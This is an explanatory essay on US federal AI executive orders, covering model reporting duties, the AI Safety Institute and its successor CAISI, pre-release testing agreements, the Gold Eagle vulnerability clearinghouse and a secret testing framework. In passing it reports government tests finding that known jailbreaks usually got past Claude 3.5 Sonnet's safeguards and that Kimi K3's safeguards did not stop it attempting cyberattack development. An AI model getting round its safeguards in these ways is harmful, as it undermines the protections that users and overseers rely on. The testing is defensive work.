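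Earlier federal AI policy had a worse record. In 2022, Stanford researchers checked more than 200 agencies for evidence that they had carried out two orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020, and found "weak and inconsistent implementation". Even a statute had evidently not been enough to make agencies act. The 2023 order's many short deadlines and the White House's regular progress reports probably helped agencies carry it out.

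But much of the completed work consisted of guidelines, memos and reports, as Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios. The number of completed tasks measures how active agencies were, and nobody has shown how much safer their work made AI.

### What companies reported

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful AI systems to report on those systems. The department did not publish the reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether they changed any official's decisions.

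Few finished models were large enough to report. Outside estimates put the best-known models of 2023 and 2024 below the reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations, and xAI's Grok 3 was probably the first public model above it. Elon Musk announced in early January 2025 that Grok 3's main training run was complete, and xAI released the model in February, after Trump had revoked the order. Because the reporting duty also covered planned training runs and large computing clusters, the department may have received reports on projects that had not yet produced a model.

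In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule to replace these interim arrangements. The rule would have required developers to report every quarter on any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they planned within the next six months, then answer questions about security and safety tests. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and estimated that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee.

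The department published this proposal 317 days after Biden signed the order. Trump revoked the order 131 days later, before the department had finished the rule. Even an order that is signed quickly can take a long time to produce a regulation. A finished rule would have been somewhat harder to remove, because an agency usually has to invite public comment before repealing a regulation.

### The AI Safety Institute

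Two days after Biden signed the 2023 order, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that the United States would create an AI safety institute, which the order had not mentioned. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST, where it took on much of the testing work the order had assigned.

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and did not rely on the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

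The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published results showing that known jailbreaks usually got past the built-in safeguards they examined. The results gave the developer and the public specific information about a weakness, which is better evidence of a practical benefit than meeting a deadline.

The institute also started TRAINS, a task force on national security testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. They could supply knowledge of weapons, hacking and disease that a standards body would lack.

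### What revocation ended

Revoking the 2023 order ended the duties that depended directly on it. Arrangements that had another basis, such as an agency's existing powers or a company's consent, lasted longer.

| Product of the 2023 order or its period | Position before revocation | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on large models and clusters | In force from January 2024 | Ended |
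| Detailed reporting rule | Proposed in September 2024 | The Commerce Department did not finish it |
| Budget office rules on agencies' use of AI | Issued in March 2024 | Trump's budget office replaced them in April 2025 but kept chief AI officers |
| AI Safety Institute | Announced in November 2023 | Became CAISI in June 2025 |
| Testing agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI | CAISI renegotiated them and added three companies |
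| The 10^26 threshold | Interim trigger for federal reports | California used the same figure in SB 53 |

The chief AI officer posts partly survived the change of administration. Biden's budget office had told agencies to appoint the officers and to publish plans for complying with its rules. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) reviewed that work three days before Trump took office. It found significant progress but concluded that senior officials were still needed to make compliance consistent. Trump's officials kept the posts but gave the officers new instructions. GAO describes the replacement memoranda as guidance for speeding up the use and purchase of AI.

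The table also helps test two predictions made before the 2024 election. Carson told Axios that whoever won would have no reason to discard the agencies' work and start again, and Axios expected agencies to have carried out most of the order before any repeal. Both were broadly right about one-off tasks, because a finished report still exists after a president revokes the order that required it, but wrong to the extent that the order's value lay in continuing duties, such as the reports on new models.

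### How CAISI fared under Trump

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he argued that under the old approach officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But the new centre's main task was close to the old institute's. It would evaluate AI systems, look for vulnerabilities and act as the industry's main contact in government.

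On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allowed tests in classified settings. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

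CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. That is about two a month since the first agreements, matching the pace of releases Neil Chilson cited when he warned about delays. The comparison is rough, because CAISI also tests released models and its tests vary in thoroughness. Still, it suggests that the government had more practice at testing than those arguing over the May 2026 draft implied.

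The following months were much less stable. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the announcement of the three agreements from its website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. But cooperation evidently continued, since Google gave the government another model before releasing it in July.

Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out that month's order. Officials were reportedly worried that advanced models could help people launch cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Some test results could be useful to attackers, but the pause also withheld findings that software companies, researchers and voters could have used. An early effect of the order was therefore to reduce public knowledge of frontier models.

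CAISI also kept losing its leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July, Axios reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head as well, according to MeriTalk.

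CAISI still had no permanent director on 13 August, when Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department about it. Khanna's letter also cited a preliminary test by CAISI and the British institute, which found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop the model from trying to develop cyberattacks. So CAISI could still do useful work, including on a Chinese open model that the voluntary framework does not cover.

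Transformer concluded that America's system for vetting models has little influence over what happens to them. CAISI has never had the power to stop a release, so the conclusion is fair if that is what influence means. A developer can still learn from CAISI's tests and fix a weakness, but outsiders cannot tell how often this happens unless CAISI or the developer publishes the results.

### Whether the orders slowed AI down

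There is no good evidence that the 2023 order reduced investment or delayed a model. Stanford's AI Index reports that private investment in American AI companies rose about 60%, from about $67 billion in 2023 to $109 billion in 2024, the order's only full calendar year. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all released major new models that year.

Investment might have grown faster without the order, so these figures do not prove that it was harmless. But a large effect should have been noticeable. For example, a developer might have blamed the order for a postponed release, or companies might have kept their training runs just below 10^26 operations. Meta's largest model of 2024 used less than half that amount, so it was not close to the limit, and xAI trained Grok 3 well above it while the order was in force.

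The reporting duty was also too small to explain much of a slowdown. Even if the Commerce Department had underestimated the work tenfold, each of 15 companies would have needed only about 20 person-months of work a year. Companies might have feared stricter rules later, but the effect of that fear is harder to measure. It is similarly hard to show that revocation helped, since investment was already rising quickly.

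Government action delayed releases in 2026, but not through the June order's review. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request in late June and released it publicly on 9 July, so most customers waited about two weeks. Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In a post quoted by teiss, a British security publication, he wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." He did not object to thorough testing.

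OpenAI said it accepted the limit partly because it was helping the administration develop the order's framework, so the order may have made the company more willing to agree. But OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, and the framework was still unfinished. The evidence is too weak to attribute the two weeks to the order.

### What agencies finished in 2026

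The June 2026 order set most of its deadlines for 2 July and 1 August. The Congressional Research Service listed the tasks a week after the first deadline, and some can be checked against later announcements.

| Task | Due | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen military and national security networks | 2 July | Little |
| Issue directives and expand AI defences for civilian agencies | 2 July | CISA's acting director promised both soon after the signing |
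| Set up the vulnerability clearinghouse | 2 July | The White House announced it on 14 July and described it as already working |
| Find grant money for research on software flaws | 2 July | Little |
| Build the classified benchmark | 1 August | No clear public confirmation |
| Design the voluntary framework | 1 August | The White House said it was finished on time but kept the text secret |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 1 August | Little |
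| Prioritise prosecutions of AI-assisted hacking | None | Continuing |

The lack of evidence about military networks is unsurprising, since a government would not advertise its weaknesses. The lack of evidence about grants and hiring is more of a problem, because secrecy there has no obvious purpose. Biden's White House regularly published lists of completed tasks that outsiders could dispute, while Trump's officials have released much less that can be checked.

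CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told a conference that the agency would give federal partners access to AI platforms within days and would soon publish binding directives on managing software flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Some of the work on that access had probably started before Trump signed the order, since an agency could hardly have arranged it from scratch so quickly.

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is the order's most visible product. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it, the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA support it, and open-source software providers take part. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse was already receiving reports of flaws, ranking them and coordinating checks.

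Mayer Brown (2026) dated the announcement to 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. That is a minor delay for a new body, and Gold Eagle may have started work earlier. A more serious problem is that the White House gave no figures for flaws confirmed or patches distributed, so outsiders cannot judge whether Gold Eagle finds problems faster than CISA and software companies already did.

Funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. Staff can move from other work for a few months, but a permanent service needs people to confirm flaws and follow up on repairs every day.

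### The secret framework

In August, a White House official said the framework was complete but did not mention the NSA's benchmark. The two may have been finished together, but the framework reportedly defines a covered model in terms of state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks rather than a test score. It is therefore unclear whether the NSA's threshold decides which models qualify, as it was meant to under the order.

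Officials reviewed the framework with companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. Attendance shows that a company was interested, but not that it agreed to submit its models. The administration has not published a list of participants.

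Companies had sent back changes to an earlier draft, but at the August meeting officials did not let them scan or photograph the final document. Even those who had seen it were therefore relying on memory, Axios found. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported concern that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. Officials said at the meeting that they planned to promote the framework at a public event later that month.

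The law firm Alston & Bird had expected it to become clearer over the summer how the order would work in practice. Instead, both supporters and opponents of regulation criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook meant to protect the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer, who opposes most such rules, told Semafor that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Fortune (2026) quoted both.

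The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Outsiders have learned that the finished framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents their models cause before release, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Michael's planned warning system may fill part of the gap in Washington, but a report to officials would not necessarily reach the public.

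The selection of trusted partners was also unsettled. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that in August it was unclear whether allied governments could qualify. In October the Federation of American Scientists was still asking NIST to publish criteria based on the work each partner does.

### Which models the government reviewed

Forlini lists four important models that the government dealt with in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 returned to the market after the company worked with officials on security. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google gave to the government before release.

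All four cases came before officials finished the framework, so they are not evidence that it works. They show that the government could examine models without it, through voluntary agreements, informal requests and, in Anthropic's case, export controls. The administration has not published a list of models reviewed since August, so developers may have submitted no models under the June order, or every leading American one.

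### What each order caused

The compulsory reports are the clearest result of the 2023 order. Companies had promised in July 2023 to test their models, but they had no general duty to tell the government about them. The order created that duty, which ended when the order did.

The AI Safety Institute is less clearly a result of Biden's order. The order created a need for tests and guidance, and the institute did much of that work. But Britain launched its own institute the same week, and the leading developers had already accepted the idea of outside testing. The United States might well have created something similar without the order, though probably with fewer assignments and less support from other agencies.

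Neither order required the May 2026 testing agreements. Companies signed them more than 15 months after Trump revoked the 2023 order and four weeks before he signed its replacement in June. The 2023 order deserves some indirect credit for them because of the staff and habits that CAISI inherited. The June order came too late to deserve any, and Frazier and Rozenshtein described its planned review as largely an extension of the agreements with more coordination.

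The June order had a greater effect on Gold Eagle. The idea was nearly a year old by then, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the administration's July 2025 action plan had recommended a similar centre for sharing information about AI threats, led by Homeland Security. But the order's 30-day deadline probably explains why the clearinghouse opened that summer, and the order is why the Treasury runs it.

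The effects easiest to credit to the 2023 order were the least durable. A duty that exists only because of an order is easy to trace to it, but ends when a president cancels the order. Testing lasted longer, partly because companies and later officials had their own reasons to continue it.

### Why some parts last

CAISI survived because the Trump administration found it useful despite disliking its origins. CAISI had trained staff, working relationships with developers and tests that could also measure Chinese models. It was easier for Lutnick to change its name and purpose than to build a replacement. Its original policy did not survive intact, however, because the administration kept the tests but stopped CAISI from publishing reports on them.

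Agreements with companies also outlast an order if both sides still benefit. A developer gets free expertise and learns of problems before customers find them, while officials learn about upcoming models. Neither benefit depends on who is president. Three days after the June order, Trump issued a directive telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. This may give the government another reason to keep the agreements, because agencies that rely on those models will want to know about their flaws whatever happens to the order.

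Companies can still abandon voluntary practices quickly. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the British AI Security Institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. In November, however, the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market in September. Access that companies can withdraw and restore within months is a weak basis for a safety system, even if it works most of the time.

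The June 2026 framework may be more fragile than the order that created it. A president normally revokes an order in public, and everyone can compare the old and new texts, but officials could rewrite an unpublished framework, or stop using it, without outsiders noticing. The order could still have lasting benefits even if its institutions do not last, because every software flaw that Gold Eagle helps to repair will stay repaired.

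### Orders and legislation

A president's order might help Congress by testing an idea, or it might reduce the pressure on Congress to pass a law. There is some evidence for the first possibility. In July 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law, but Congress did not pass it. California's legislators went further. They adopted the 10^26 threshold from the revoked federal order in SB 53, so it now has legal force in the state where most frontier developers are based.

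The June 2026 order does not appear to have reduced interest in legislation. House members introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act the following month. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued in August that civilians should be in charge of AI oversight, while the order gives the decision on covered models to the NSA. The Congressional Research Service listed an existing bill that would require evaluations of some models before release, and suggested that Congress consider whether voluntary cooperation is enough.

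Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI before either order, so its failure to pass one afterwards is weak evidence that the orders took the place of legislation. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded from the cancelled signing in May that stability would have to come from Congress. A statute would prevent any one official from abolishing CAISI and could require it to publish its findings. Carrying out the statute would still require money and willing officials, as Stanford's study of the 2020 act shows.
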